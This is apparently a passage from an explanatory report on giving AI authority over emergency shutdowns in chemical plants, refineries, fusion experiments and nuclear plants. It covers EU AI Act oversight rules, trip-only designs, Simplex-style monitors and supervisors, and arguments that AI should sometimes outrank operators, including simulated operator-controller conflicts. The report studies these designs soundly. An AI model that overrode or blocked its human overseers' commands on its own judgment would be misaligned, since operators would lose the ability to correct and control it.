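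The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
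- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve every action in advance. The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but no equivalent for industrial plants. An AI could close the separator's inlet valve without approval and still satisfy Article 14, if people could oversee it and intervene where appropriate.

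The power to override an AI's shutdown can be dangerous. An operator who reopens the inlet while the pressure is still rising creates the danger the safeguard was meant to prevent. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" probably allow a design that keeps the valve closed until the pressure has fallen, though the article does not cover this case.

A button that stops the AI causes a similar difficulty. If an operator halts a model that runs a distillation column, ordinary automation or manual control can take over, but halting a model that serves as a safeguard removes a layer of protection. This is safe only if another layer covers the same hazard or the plant stops as well.

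The legal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the way the Act divides responsibility for automation bias, because its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. In a control room, the deployer determines much of that context, and a warning in the provider's manual does not change the number of alarms, the length of shifts or the way managers react to a needless trip.

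### Whether the Act covers a plant's shutdown system

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that an AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act either through EU product-safety law or because the Act lists its use. The list includes critical infrastructure, but that category covers only digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, not chemical plants or refineries.

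Even in those sectors, the conditions are narrow. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines require that the AI be a safety component and that the organisation using it be designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. A power station might meet both conditions, but a plant that makes plastics or petrol would not, even if its contents are dangerous.

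It is hard to tell whether the law treats AI that only advises as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald lists as high-risk a model that detects anomalies in electricity-grid data to monitor critical functions, including shutdown procedures. But the European Commission says a model that warns the grid control centre of an impending outage is not high-risk, because it is one precaution among several and only gives the operator more options. Leaving the decision to a person can therefore help keep a model out of the high-risk category, where the law requires human oversight.

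AI in a chemical plant is more likely to be classed as high-risk through product-safety law. This applies if the AI system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and the product requires a third-party conformity assessment, an independent check that it meets the rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give two examples close to the separator. One is an AI system in pressure equipment that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. The other is an AI system in equipment for explosive atmospheres that monitors gas concentrations and commands a shutdown. Both are safety components, but they are high-risk only if the equipment needs the independent check. Manufacturers of simple, low-risk products can often do the assessment themselves.

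Some AI outside the safety system may also count as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes models used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission had already given the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. That AI is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide or an explosion. A model that chooses the separator's pressure setpoint might count for the same reason, although its owner could argue that the independent trip and relief valve keep its errors from endangering anyone.

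The Machinery Regulation covers compressors and other machines. Since the July amendment, most of the AI Act, including Article 14, no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments under the two laws.

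These product laws may leave a gap, because a chemical plant is not usually a single product. An owner might train a model on the site's own data and connect it to an emergency shutdown system that acts on several units. The European Commission says add-ons and remote services can be high-risk, but only if they meet the same conditions as other AI. If the model is neither a regulated product nor a safety component of one, Article 14 would not apply to it, even if it could shut down the entire site.

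In December 2026, none of the high-risk requirements applies yet. The July amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates, most of which appear in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, work out as follows for plants:

| Where the AI is used | Legal route | Date for human-oversight requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in electricity, gas, heating or water supply, at a designated critical entity | Critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
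| Safety component of pressure equipment or explosive-atmosphere equipment that needs third-party assessment | Product-safety law and the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk safety component of a machine | Machinery Regulation, once amended | By 2 August 2028 |
| Chemical plant's site-wide ESD system, if the AI is not part of a regulated product | Probably none | None |

Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. McCann FitzGerald explains that critical-infrastructure AI in use before 2 December 2027 stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. If retraining a model counts as a significant design change, it could bring a plant's existing system under the rules.

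Companies that use AI now have a general duty under European Union law to support the AI literacy of their staff, which would include operators who receive the AI's advice. They do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Norway's offshore rules, which the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority oversees, more specifically protect a person's ability to start a shutdown with the independent pushbutton. This requirement does not let anyone cancel a shutdown, whereas Article 14 refers generally to overriding or reversing an AI's output. The Norwegian approach seems better suited to a hazardous plant, because starting a needless shutdown usually does less harm than cancelling a necessary one.

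### What refinery workers sought

The United Steelworkers (USW) represents about 30,000 workers at US refineries and petrochemical plants, including many of the operators who would have to respond to an AI's recommendation. In August 2025, its delegates met to approve proposals for a new national contract, including one on AI. Mike Smith, who chaired the union's oil bargaining programme, told Reuters reporter Seba that the AI proposal was meant to protect workers while the union tried to understand the technology's effects.

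The public statements were mostly about jobs. In OPIS's *US Refineries, Union to Begin Contract Talks in January*, Smith said the union wanted to prevent uses of technology that "may displace or diminish our members or their jobs". According to the World Socialist Web Site's *Workers furious after USW announce sellout deal for 30,000 refinery workers* (2026), the union's programme called for guarantees that companies would not use AI to eliminate jobs. The site is strongly hostile to the union's leadership. *Oil workers at the intersection* (2025), a report by the global union federation IndustriALL, also mentioned risks to skills and oversight as companies adopt AI for maintenance, automation and safety monitoring.

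Standards for using AI in the plants were still a sticking point hours before the old contract expired, according to sources quoted in Seba's *Union, Marathon meeting as strike deadline looms for U.S. refineries*. One source complained that Marathon Petroleum, which negotiated for the companies, was addressing AI but "not addressing it in a good way".

The union adopted the national agreement on 6 February 2026. Seba and Jao, in *Union agrees to US refineries contract, averting nationwide strike*, reported a 15% pay rise over four years and a $2,500 signing bonus, but did not mention any terms on AI. The World Socialist Web Site wrote that the deal contained no binding language to protect jobs from new technology, and that the union's brief announcements left out the contract terms. These accounts may therefore not cover every provision.

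BP said the national agreement did not bind it at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana. Allwork.Space reported that BP proposed that the union there waive its right to bargain over the operational impacts of AI and automation. The union also alleged that BP wanted to use AI to monitor employees, according to ArcaMax. Union members rejected the company's final offer with 98% of the vote, and BP locked them out. The lockout had lasted almost five months when Great Lakes Now published *Inside the nearly 5-month labor lockout at BP's Whiting refinery* in August 2026. BP objected to how the union described the company's demands and said its proposals were not unique or novel.

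None of the reported proposals specified whether an AI could shut down a unit or whether an operator could overrule it. Protecting jobs does not answer that question, because a company could promise never to replace an operator with AI and still let a model shut down a unit without an operator's consent. It could also require consent for every AI shutdown while cutting the crew to one person per shift.

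The two issues still affect each other. An operator working alone has nobody to send to the vessel to check a doubtful reading, which weakens the argument based on human senses. A union that has waived its right to bargain over the operational impacts of AI might have little say if the company later changes who decides on a shutdown.

### The cost of asking for confirmation

Critics of this position object that a required confirmation takes time and adds another way for the shutdown to fail. Suppose an AI-ordered trip on the separator were as reliable as the conventional one, with a PFD of 0.0166. If it also needed consent from an operator who fails one time in ten, as HSE assumes, the PFD would become

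1 − (1 − 0.0166) × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.115.

That is about seven times higher and too high even for SIL 1. HSE's best figure for operators, one failure in a hundred, gives about 0.026, still roughly 60% worse than the trip alone. Both results assume that the operator has time to respond, but there isn't enough time when the flare valve sticks.

Supporters reply that confirmation prevents needless shutdowns. If the model recommends a shutdown because a technician is testing a sensor, an operator who knows about the test can refuse, avoiding lost production and a hazardous restart. Suppose the model recommends twenty shutdowns a year, only one of them necessary, and the operator correctly rejects fifteen of the nineteen false ones. Confirmation then reduces needless shutdowns from nineteen to four, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the operator fails to approve the necessary one.

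This reply works well when a conventional trip covers the same hazard. If the operator doesn't respond, the trip still closes the valve at the fixed limit, and the plant loses only the benefit of acting earlier.

The case for giving a person the final word is much weaker for hazards that only the model can detect in time, such as the slow build-up of unreacted material in a cooled reactor. Under a veto rule, the plant would shut down unless the operator objected, so an absent or overloaded operator could not prevent the shutdown by failing to respond. But a false recommendation would also stop the plant if nobody answered it, and an operator who wrongly distrusted the model could still block a necessary shutdown.

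## The view that AI may start a shutdown but never prevent one

Under trip-only authority, a model may start a shutdown without the operator's consent, but it may never delay, block, bypass or reset one. This limits the harm a mistaken model can do. If the model detects unreacted material building up in the cooled reactor, the feed stops even if nobody is at the desk. If it misses the build-up, the fixed limits and the operator's pushbutton still work as they did before the company installed the model.

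### How the AI connects to the trip

The separator's inlet valve would close if the pressure passed its limit, the operator pressed the button, or the model sent a trip signal. None of these could cancel another.

Engineers can implement this rule with three simple switches wired in series on the line whose signal holds the valve open. The safety controller opens the first switch, the pushbutton opens the second and the model opens the third. Opening any of them cuts the signal and closes the valve, so the model cannot prevent a shutdown by wrongly keeping its own switch closed. A latch then keeps the valve shut until a person resets the latch, even if the model's output returns to normal. The model controls only when the shutdown starts, and the cause-and-effect chart determines the sequence of steps.

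Engineers also have to decide what happens when the model's computer crashes. If its switch opens, every crash stops the plant, but if the switch stays closed, the plant keeps running with the protection it had before the model was added. A conventional trip usually has to shut the plant down when it fails, because the plant depends on it. A model that can only start a shutdown can safely fail without triggering one, as long as nothing depends on it.

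The model must not vote against the conventional sensors. In a two-out-of-three arrangement with one pressure sensor and two models, the models could outvote a correct high reading and block a trip. Several models can still vote among themselves on whether to open their own switch.

A model that can start a shutdown adds only modest protection against a hazard that the conventional trip already covers. The inlet valve and its pilot valve contribute 0.0109 of the separator trip's PFD of 0.0166, and the model would have to use the same valves. Even a perfect model with its own sensor could therefore reduce the PFD only to 0.0109. The better reason to add a model is to catch hazards that have no automatic trip.

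How strictly an assessor should treat such a model is debatable. Usage level C in ISO/IEC TR 5469 includes AI that clearly further reduces risk and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. Trip-only authority fits that description well, but an assessor could argue that a model able to close a valve makes automatic decisions inside the safety system, which would put it at level A1. Even level C excludes a model that no known set of methods can make safe enough.

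### Designs that keep an AI controller in check

TR 5469 also covers designs that limit the damage when an AI component is wrong. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three of them, based on a late draft of TR 5469.

One is a supervisor with constraints, a function that keeps the AI's actions within a range known to be safe. On the separator, a model could choose the pressure setpoint, and the supervisor would reject any value above a maximum that engineers have set. The engineers need to know the safe maximum in advance, including for unusual conditions.

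Another design switches from the AI to a simpler, non-AI backup when a detector finds unsafe conditions. The backup may perform less well, and it can be just a fail-safe action that stops the process.

If engineers know neither a safe range nor a safe backup, they can use several models and combine their outputs by voting. Egawa and Mariani list ways to make the models less likely to share a mistake, such as using separate teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. Voting is the weakest of the three designs for a plant with few recorded emergencies, because models that learned from the same uneventful years may all miss the same emergency, even if their software is very different.

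Myklebust and colleagues combine these designs in a single safety function. The model's output passes through voting and limiting logic, and a supervisor can switch to a backup. They suggest a person as the supervisor, helped by a separate component that monitors the model's inputs and outputs. A person could decide whether the model needs retraining, but would be too slow to supervise a trip that has to act within seconds.

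The switching design has a longer history in control engineering under the name Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a controller while it operates instead of proving beforehand that it is always safe. It works in a repeating cycle:

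1. The AI controller reads the state of the plant and proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the plant safe.
3. If it could, the AI's action goes ahead.
4. If the plant is about to leave the region from which the backup can recover, a switch gives control to the backup.

The monitor has to switch to the backup well before the plant reaches a dangerous state. Suppose the separator's pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar per second, the monitor checks it once a second, and the backup takes eight seconds to close a valve. The pressure could rise by 4.5 bar in those nine seconds, so the monitor has to switch at least 4.5 bar below the dangerous level. If the pressure can actually rise twice as fast, that margin is only half of what the backup needs. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) expresses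 this requirement mathematically. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the backup can recover.

Simplex is attractive because the AI itself can remain unverified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought in which the monitor, the switching logic and the backup must be verified instead, and these are much simpler than the AI.

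Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, apply this idea to industrial systems. If a plant already has an independent safety function, they would leave it unchanged and add a monitor that returns control to the existing automation when the AI performs badly. A bad AI controller then mainly reduces reliability, by causing more trips. They would even let such a controller keep learning in service.

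Without an independent safety function, the company has to show that the monitor detects trouble in time, that the old controller can recover, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail. Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable if the process changes slowly enough.

Simplex protects a plant from an AI that controls it, whereas trip-only authority lets an AI protect the plant from other failures. A company could use both, preferably with separate models for control and monitoring, so that no model has to detect a danger it caused.

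### Fusion experiments

Some fusion experiments already let a learned model trigger protection. A tokamak is a machine that uses magnetic fields to confine a ring of extremely hot, electrically charged gas called plasma. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly loses its confinement, releasing heat and creating electromagnetic forces that can damage the machine. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plasma typically loses its heat in about a millisecond. That leaves no time to ask an operator. One defence is to inject a large amount of gas just before the heat loss, which radiates the heat away more evenly and ends the discharge (a single run of the machine).

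The Chinese tokamak EAST used this arrangement in dedicated experiments in 2019 and 2020. *Real-time prediction of high-density EAST disruptions* (Hu et al., 2021) describes a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, whose alarm triggered an injection of neon. The model's inputs included the plasma's density, current and position, and each calculation took about a quarter of a millisecond. The predicted probability of a disruption had to stay above a threshold for 10 milliseconds to trigger the injection, according to a conference poster by Hu (2020).

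This design separates a learned estimate of the risk from a fixed rule for acting on it. Engineers can read and test the rule even if they cannot explain the estimate. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) makes the same separation and points out that the alarm threshold must be set before operation, whereas researchers can try many thresholds on old data. The warning time needed also depends on the response, since gas injection requires little and a controlled reduction of the plasma current requires much more.

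Yang's *Real-time disruption prediction in the plasma control system of HL-2A* describes a deep neural network used at HL-2A, another Chinese tokamak, whose inputs included the plasma's current, density, position and radiation. In two discharges, the network's trigger released gas, and the mitigated disruption began 4 milliseconds later in one and 12 milliseconds later in the other.

The original network took 17 milliseconds per calculation, which was too slow. Yang reduced this to 0.3 milliseconds, but detection in tests fell from 92.2% to 88.0% and false alarms rose from 2.5% to 12.1% of normal discharges.

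Zhou and colleagues built a system for EXL-50U, a tokamak owned by the Chinese company ENN. It reads eight signals and is designed to command gas injection in under a millisecond. They tested its predictions on new discharges and tested the injection hardware, but do not report that the model triggered an injection. For comparison, *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) gives figures for APODIS, a learned predictor used at the European tokamak JET.

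| Machine | Disruptions detected | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET (APODIS) | 85.4% | 2.5% | 350 milliseconds on average |
| HL-2A | 230 of 240 (95.8%) | 32 of 142 normal discharges (22.5%) | Early enough for massive gas injection in 81.5% of disruptions |
| EXL-50U | 42 of 51 (82.4%) | 18 of 109 normal discharges (16.5%) | Detection counted only if at least 15 milliseconds ahead |

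A detection rate can overstate protection. On HL-2A, the model missed only about 4% of disruptions, but more than 18% would not have been mitigated in time by massive gas injection.

Zhou and colleagues' results also worsened over time. The false alarm rate averaged 7.2% when they mixed discharges from different periods for training and testing, but it was 16.5% on later discharges.

The research teams tested these models on their own machines, and neither Yang nor Zhou and colleagues report that the models were certified to a functional safety standard. A learned model is not always necessary. Sabbagh (2025) describes a forecaster based on physical equations that triggered gas injection at the South Korean tokamak KSTAR. On databases from three machines, its accuracy was between 98.6% and 100%, although it covered only one type of event, in which the plasma drifts vertically.

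Fusion experiments show that a learned model can trigger protection faster than any person could, but doing the same in a chemical plant is harder. Zhou and colleagues had 537 disruptions for training and validation, far more emergencies than one plant is likely to record. A false alarm at EXL-50U also ends a discharge that lasts only seconds, while a needless trip at a refinery can stop production for much longer.

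### Flame detectors

One example from industrial plants is the FL4000 flame detector, which contains a neural network. Its manufacturer, General Monitors (2006), announced that FM, an American testing organisation, had certified it for hazardous environments such as refineries and offshore platforms.

The detector has four infrared sensors, and a neural network classifies their signals, according to the current brochure from MSA Safety (2024), which now sells the detector. General Monitors' *Safety Manual* lists fires the detector can pick up, including burning petrol, jet fuel and alcohol. The network is meant to distinguish these fires from lightning, reflected sunlight, welding and hot objects. The detector then sends an electrical current or switches a relay. The plant's engineers decide whether this sounds an alarm, starts the firefighting equipment or shuts down part of the site.

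MSA Safety describes the detector as "SIL 3 Suitable" and certified by FM to IEC 61508. This shows that a neural network can be part of a certified safety loop, but not that a network watching a whole process could get the same certificate. The detector has only four sensors and only has to recognize flames. Its makers can light as many test fires as they need, but a chemical company cannot repeatedly cause runaway reactions to train a model.

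The SIL rating also does not show how often the network mistakes a fire for sunlight. Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, explain that engineers calculate the failure probability of a safety function from its hardware. The standards require software to be developed and tested so strictly that engineers may treat its remaining chance of failure as negligible. General Monitors calls the detector highly immune to false alarms, but a plant owner would need measured rates of false alarms and missed fires to compare it with the fusion predictors.

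### DNV's study for the Norwegian regulator

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority commissioned Markussen and colleagues at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, to study AI and the risk of major accidents offshore. They do not expect AI to be used inside safety functions in the near future, because the standards are demanding and most offshore trips use such simple logic that a model's added complexity is hard to justify.

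They do mention one longer-term possibility close to trip-only authority. Where only a person can start a safety function today, AI could be added as a second way to start it. An extra trigger would also help most in these cases, because the standards recommend assuming that a barrier activated by a person reduces risk by no more than a factor of ten.

Suppose an operator misses one emergency in ten and a model misses two in ten. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only two emergencies in a hundred. But both may rely on the same faulty data, which would make the improvement much smaller.

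DNV's main concern is that unsafe conditions may go undetected. If an AI controller encounters a situation it was not trained for, there may be no alarm, and a working shutdown button is useless if nobody realises they need to press it. Markussen and colleagues therefore want a way to detect unsafe conditions that does not depend on the system containing the AI. A conventional trip with its own sensor provides this for any hazard the sensor can measure. They add that introducing AI into process control may require replacing a manual shutdown with an automatic one, which would need more sensors and more advanced logic.

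They also warn that a manual override is not independent if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI. The separator's wiring avoids this problem by giving the pushbutton its own switch.

### Needless trips

Critics object that a model that can trip a plant will sometimes do so unnecessarily, causing lost production and a hazardous restart. Trip-only authority also prevents the model from correcting a false alarm from another source. Even if the model correctly identifies a pressure sensor as stuck high, it has to let the conventional trip go ahead.

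Supporters accept some unneeded shutdowns because these are easier to notice and correct than a missed emergency. A company can run the model for months without connecting it to the shutdown system and count how often it would have stopped the plant. The company can then raise the threshold for a shutdown, require two different models to agree, or have the model start a milder response, such as cutting the feed. If the model still causes too many shutdowns, the company can disconnect it and keep all the protection the plant had before.

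This reply depends on stopping being safe. Markussen and colleagues give as counterexamples the systems that hold a drilling rig in position and those that control its ballast. Shutting down the whole process does not make either system safe, so rigs usually need an independent control function that can take over. For such systems, a needless AI trip could cause an accident, and a rule that the AI may only start a shutdown offers little protection.

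### The temptation to relax older safeguards

Even if the model cannot block a conventional trip, managers may weaken the trip because they trust the model. They might test the valves less often, raise a fixed limit, or put fewer operators on each shift. Markussen and colleagues warn that companies could use continuous analysis of plant data to justify longer test intervals, which would leave dangerous faults undiscovered for longer.

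Testing the separator's inlet valve every two years instead of every year would double the valve's PFD to 0.0166 and raise the PFD of the whole trip to 0.0249. The accident frequency for a blocked gas outlet would rise from about 7 to 10.5 per million years, above the illustrative limit of 10. The model could not make up for this because it relies on the same valve. Even with a perfect model that had its own sensor, the trip's PFD would be 0.0192, which is higher than with yearly testing and no model.

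MSA Safety already advertises a similar saving for flame detectors, saying that the longer range and wider view of its newer model reduce the number a plant needs. Using fewer may be reasonable when engineers have checked the coverage, but the example shows how easily plants can end up installing fewer safeguards because each one is better.

Supporters answer that a company's risk calculations should give the model no credit for reducing risk. Test intervals, fixed limits and staffing would have to be adequate for a plant without AI, and the company would have to justify any change to them without citing the model. The company could also disconnect the model during some drills to check that people can manage without it.

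Those rules are sensible, but they depend on managers following them for years, often under pressure to cut costs. The rules also cannot fully control how much operators come to rely on the model. If the operator in the earlier example began to miss 50 in 100 emergencies instead of 10, the operator and the model together would miss 10, as many as the operator missed alone before the company added the model.

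## The view that AI should sometimes outrank the operator

Under trip-only authority, the model can stop the feed to the cooled reactor, but an operator who believes this was a false alarm can reset the latch and restart the feed. People who want a stronger role for AI would not let the operator override the model in a case like this, at least while the danger lasts. Depending on the situation, the model would have as much authority as the operator, or more.

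Supporters of this view argue that some emergencies develop faster than a person can notice, diagnose and correct them, and that people under stress often make mistakes. They can also point out that plants have long used automatic systems that overrule the operator. A conventional trip, for example, closes a separator's inlet valve whatever the operator thinks.

### How long an operator needs

A common rule of thumb is to count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard only if the operator has at least 10 minutes to respond, or 20 to 30 if someone has to go into the plant to turn a valve by hand. Designers of nuclear plants often follow a stricter rule that every protective action needed in the first 30 minutes must be automatic.

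Even an operator who should have enough time to respond may not manage the task. Angela Summers, a safety-systems specialist who heads SIS-TECH Solutions, told BIC Magazine that many plants count the operator as a safeguard without fully checking that the response would work. In her example, an inlet valve fails open and the operator follows the procedure to close it, but the valve does not respond. The operator then has to decide whether to send a colleague to look at the valve, isolate the line further upstream or try something else. Summers says the safeguard "is still an assumption" until the plant has tested the response under realistic conditions.

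Error rates under pressure also support the argument. Wen uses an error rate of 1% for a trained person who is not under stress, 5.6% to 35% for time pressure and stress, and 20% to 30% for mental fatigue. But Wen concludes from such figures that companies should do more to make people reliable, and warns against increasing automation while ignoring human error.

Drilling shows why a few minutes can matter. When a drill reaches rock under high pressure, gas or liquid can flow into the well, which drillers call a kick. The driller has to notice the extra flow, stop the pumps and close the blowout preventer, a set of heavy valves on top of the well. Automated well control takes these steps itself when the flow readings indicate a kick. If fluid enters at half a cubic metre per minute, a driller who takes five minutes to close the well lets in 2.5 cubic metres, while a system that takes one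 minute lets in only half a cubic metre. A smaller kick is easier to control, because gas expands as it rises.

However, designers sometimes leave the final decision to people even when time is short. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. Pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but the system cannot fly it for them, and they may ignore the instruction if they are sure it is wrong.

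General advice on dividing work between people and AI is hard to apply to emergency shutdowns. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which covers AI in critical infrastructure, suggests full automation for low-risk or time-critical tasks and a human in the loop for high-consequence decisions. An emergency shutdown can be both time-critical and high-consequence, so the advice can support either full automation or a human in the loop.

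Another argument for AI authority rests on accuracy rather than speed. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a control-room fault that an automated alert is much better than the operator at recognising. Given the consequences of each kind of mistake in that scenario, a rational operator always does what the alert indicates, and so contributes nothing to the decision. If a plant were in this situation, asking for the operator's consent would only add delay. But the result depends on how accurate the alert is and how harmful each mistake would be, and a plant's managers may not know either for a rare emergency.

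### Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis

The best-known principle of human-centred automation is that the human must have final authority over the machine. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) uses probability theory to argue that following it is sometimes a mistake. Its examples come from driving.

In one example, the car in front slows sharply and the driver does not brake. A computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes without the driver's approval. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer may be wrong about the traffic and about whether the driver is already braking, and that these two errors are independent. They also assume that the warning and the automatic brakes work reliably once the computer activates them.

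Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises a real danger, *n* the probability that it correctly notices the driver's inaction, and *h* the probability that the driver responds to a warning. Then, when the danger is real and the driver has done nothing:

chance of preventing the accident with a warning = d × n × h

chance of preventing the accident with automatic braking = d × n

Since *h* cannot be more than 1, automatic braking is always at least as likely as the warning to prevent the accident. For example, if *d* and *h* were both 0.9 and *n* were 0.99, the warning would prevent about 80% of accidents and automatic braking about 89%.

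The computer can also intervene when the road is safe. If it mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one with probability *f*, the chance of a wrong intervention is f × n for both designs. But a needless warning annoys the driver and may make them distrust later ones, while needless braking may cause a rear-end collision.

In the second example, the driver is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer, or ignore the driver's steering for a while. Inagaki and Sheridan call stiffening the wheel soft protection, because the driver can overcome it by pushing harder, and ignoring the steering hard protection. By the same reasoning as before, hard protection prevents the most accidents, since it is the only option that works even if the driver persists. It is also the worst option when the computer is wrong, because it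 stops the driver from making a safe lane change.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that letting a machine take authority on its own initiative is effective and indispensable for avoiding such accidents. The mathematics shows only that removing the need for a human response prevents more accidents of the kind the computer can recognise. It does not compare those accidents with the harm from needless interventions, so it does not show that automatic action is better overall. If real emergencies are very rare, even a small *f* could produce far more wrong interventions than right ones.

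Their discussion of timing is more helpful to supporters of AI authority. A computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but a late warning leaves the person less time to respond. If the computer can act on its own, it can wait longer because it doesn't have to leave time for a human response. In the cooled reactor, a model that relies on the operator to stop the feed might need to raise the alarm ten minutes before the feed must stop, when the pattern is still ambiguous. A model that can stop the feed itself could use most of those ten minutes to confirm the problem.

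Some of the assumptions are less realistic in a control room than in a car. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a computer can easily tell whether a driver is braking. But a plant operator may respond to a problem by radioing a colleague to close a valve by hand, which the AI would not detect. The operator's and the AI's judgements may also not be independent if both rely on the same faulty instrument.

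An earlier study, Inagaki's *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (1995), is closer to industrial plants because it deals with people supervising large, complex systems. It accounts for their distrust of warnings, their misunderstanding of the situation and changes in the process over time. Inagaki again finds it unwise to keep the human in control at all times, and recommends shifting responsibility between person and computer as the situation requires.

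The nuclear industry has considered designs of this kind. A review by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, covers automation that takes on more work when an operator is overloaded or performing badly. Puisa, Artioli and Nelson (2025), of the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, expect nuclear plants to give AI-based automation more responsibility, but people will still be able to take control when necessary, in their view.

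People may not accept a machine that overrules them, even when it is right. Inagaki and two colleagues tested both driving examples in a simulator, with a computer that never made a mistake. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but accepted hard protection against a lane change less willingly. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (Itoh, Inagaki and Moray, 1999) also treats it as an open question whether people will accept automation that takes over decisions under time pressure.

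### What happens when the operator and the AI disagree

Giving a model and an operator equal authority requires a rule for resolving conflicting commands. Suppose the model commands the separator's inlet valve to close while the operator commands it to open. If commands to close always take priority, the arrangement is nearly the same as trip-only authority. If commands to stay open always take priority, the AI can prevent a shutdown. If the valve follows the latest command, it may move back and forth while the pressure rises.

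He Wen's doctoral thesis, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (2023), distinguishes conflicts over what the readings are, what they mean and what to do about them. A conflict over action can arise only if the machine has the same priority as the operator or a higher one, because otherwise the operator can take over. The chemical engineer Faisal Khan supervised the thesis.

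Wen simulated three conflicts between an operator and a controller on a two-phase separator. Both could move the same valve, but the controller relied on an electronic level sensor while the operator read a separate gauge on the vessel. In the first, the sensor reported a rising level although the real level was normal. The operator suspected sand had fouled the sensor and flushed it, which solved the problem. In the second, the operator and the controller worked against each other for five minutes until the operator reset the sensor.

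The third conflict ended in an accident. The sensor registered a rising level, so the controller began to close the inlet valve. The operator's gauge showed a falling level, so the operator opened it. After more than seven minutes of this, the valve broke and stuck fully open, and the tank overflowed 20 seconds later.

The simulation shows how a struggle over one valve could cause an accident, but it cannot show how likely this is. It used a simple control formula in place of a human operator, and real operators might have stopped to find out why the two readings differed.

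Wen proposes that once someone has confirmed a sensor fault, the operator should have clear priority, be able to switch the system to manual, and have simple instructions for resolving the conflict. This rule is sensible once the fault has been found, but the danger may be greatest before then. In the first two simulated conflicts, the operator successfully repaired the fault 200 and 300 seconds after the alarm, and in the third the operator never found it.

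In a more general discussion, *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen (2023) argues that AI should not currently have priority over people because it cannot make value judgements. Wen admits that this leaves the AI unable to resist sabotage by a person, and suggests that another human who is not involved in running the system might settle the conflict immediately.

Khan also favours AI that works alongside people. Texas A&M Engineering reports that his group is combining artificial and human intelligence in process safety rather than replacing people in operational decisions. So the researchers who have studied these conflicts most closely in process plants take the problem seriously but do not support AI that outranks the operator.

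Until anyone knows who is right, the simplest rule is to choose the safer state. On the separator, the order to close would take precedence. This would have ended the third simulated conflict at once, although the vessel might have drained and production would have stopped. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) similarly advises operators who receive an uncertain estimate from a model to trigger the safety barrier rather than do nothing.

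The rule works only if engineers know in advance which state is safer. Where they do not, as with a drilling rig's positioning system, someone or something has to judge the situation.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania is the classic example of operators wrongly overriding automation. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying the second reactor's steam generators with water stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling. A relief valve had opened to reduce the pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water was escaping.

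About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which forced more water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. They concluded that the system was becoming too full, which they had been trained to avoid. Within a few minutes they had switched off one emergency pump and greatly reduced the flow from the other. But the reactor was losing water, and steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing up the level in the pressuriser. The core overheated and about half of it melted.

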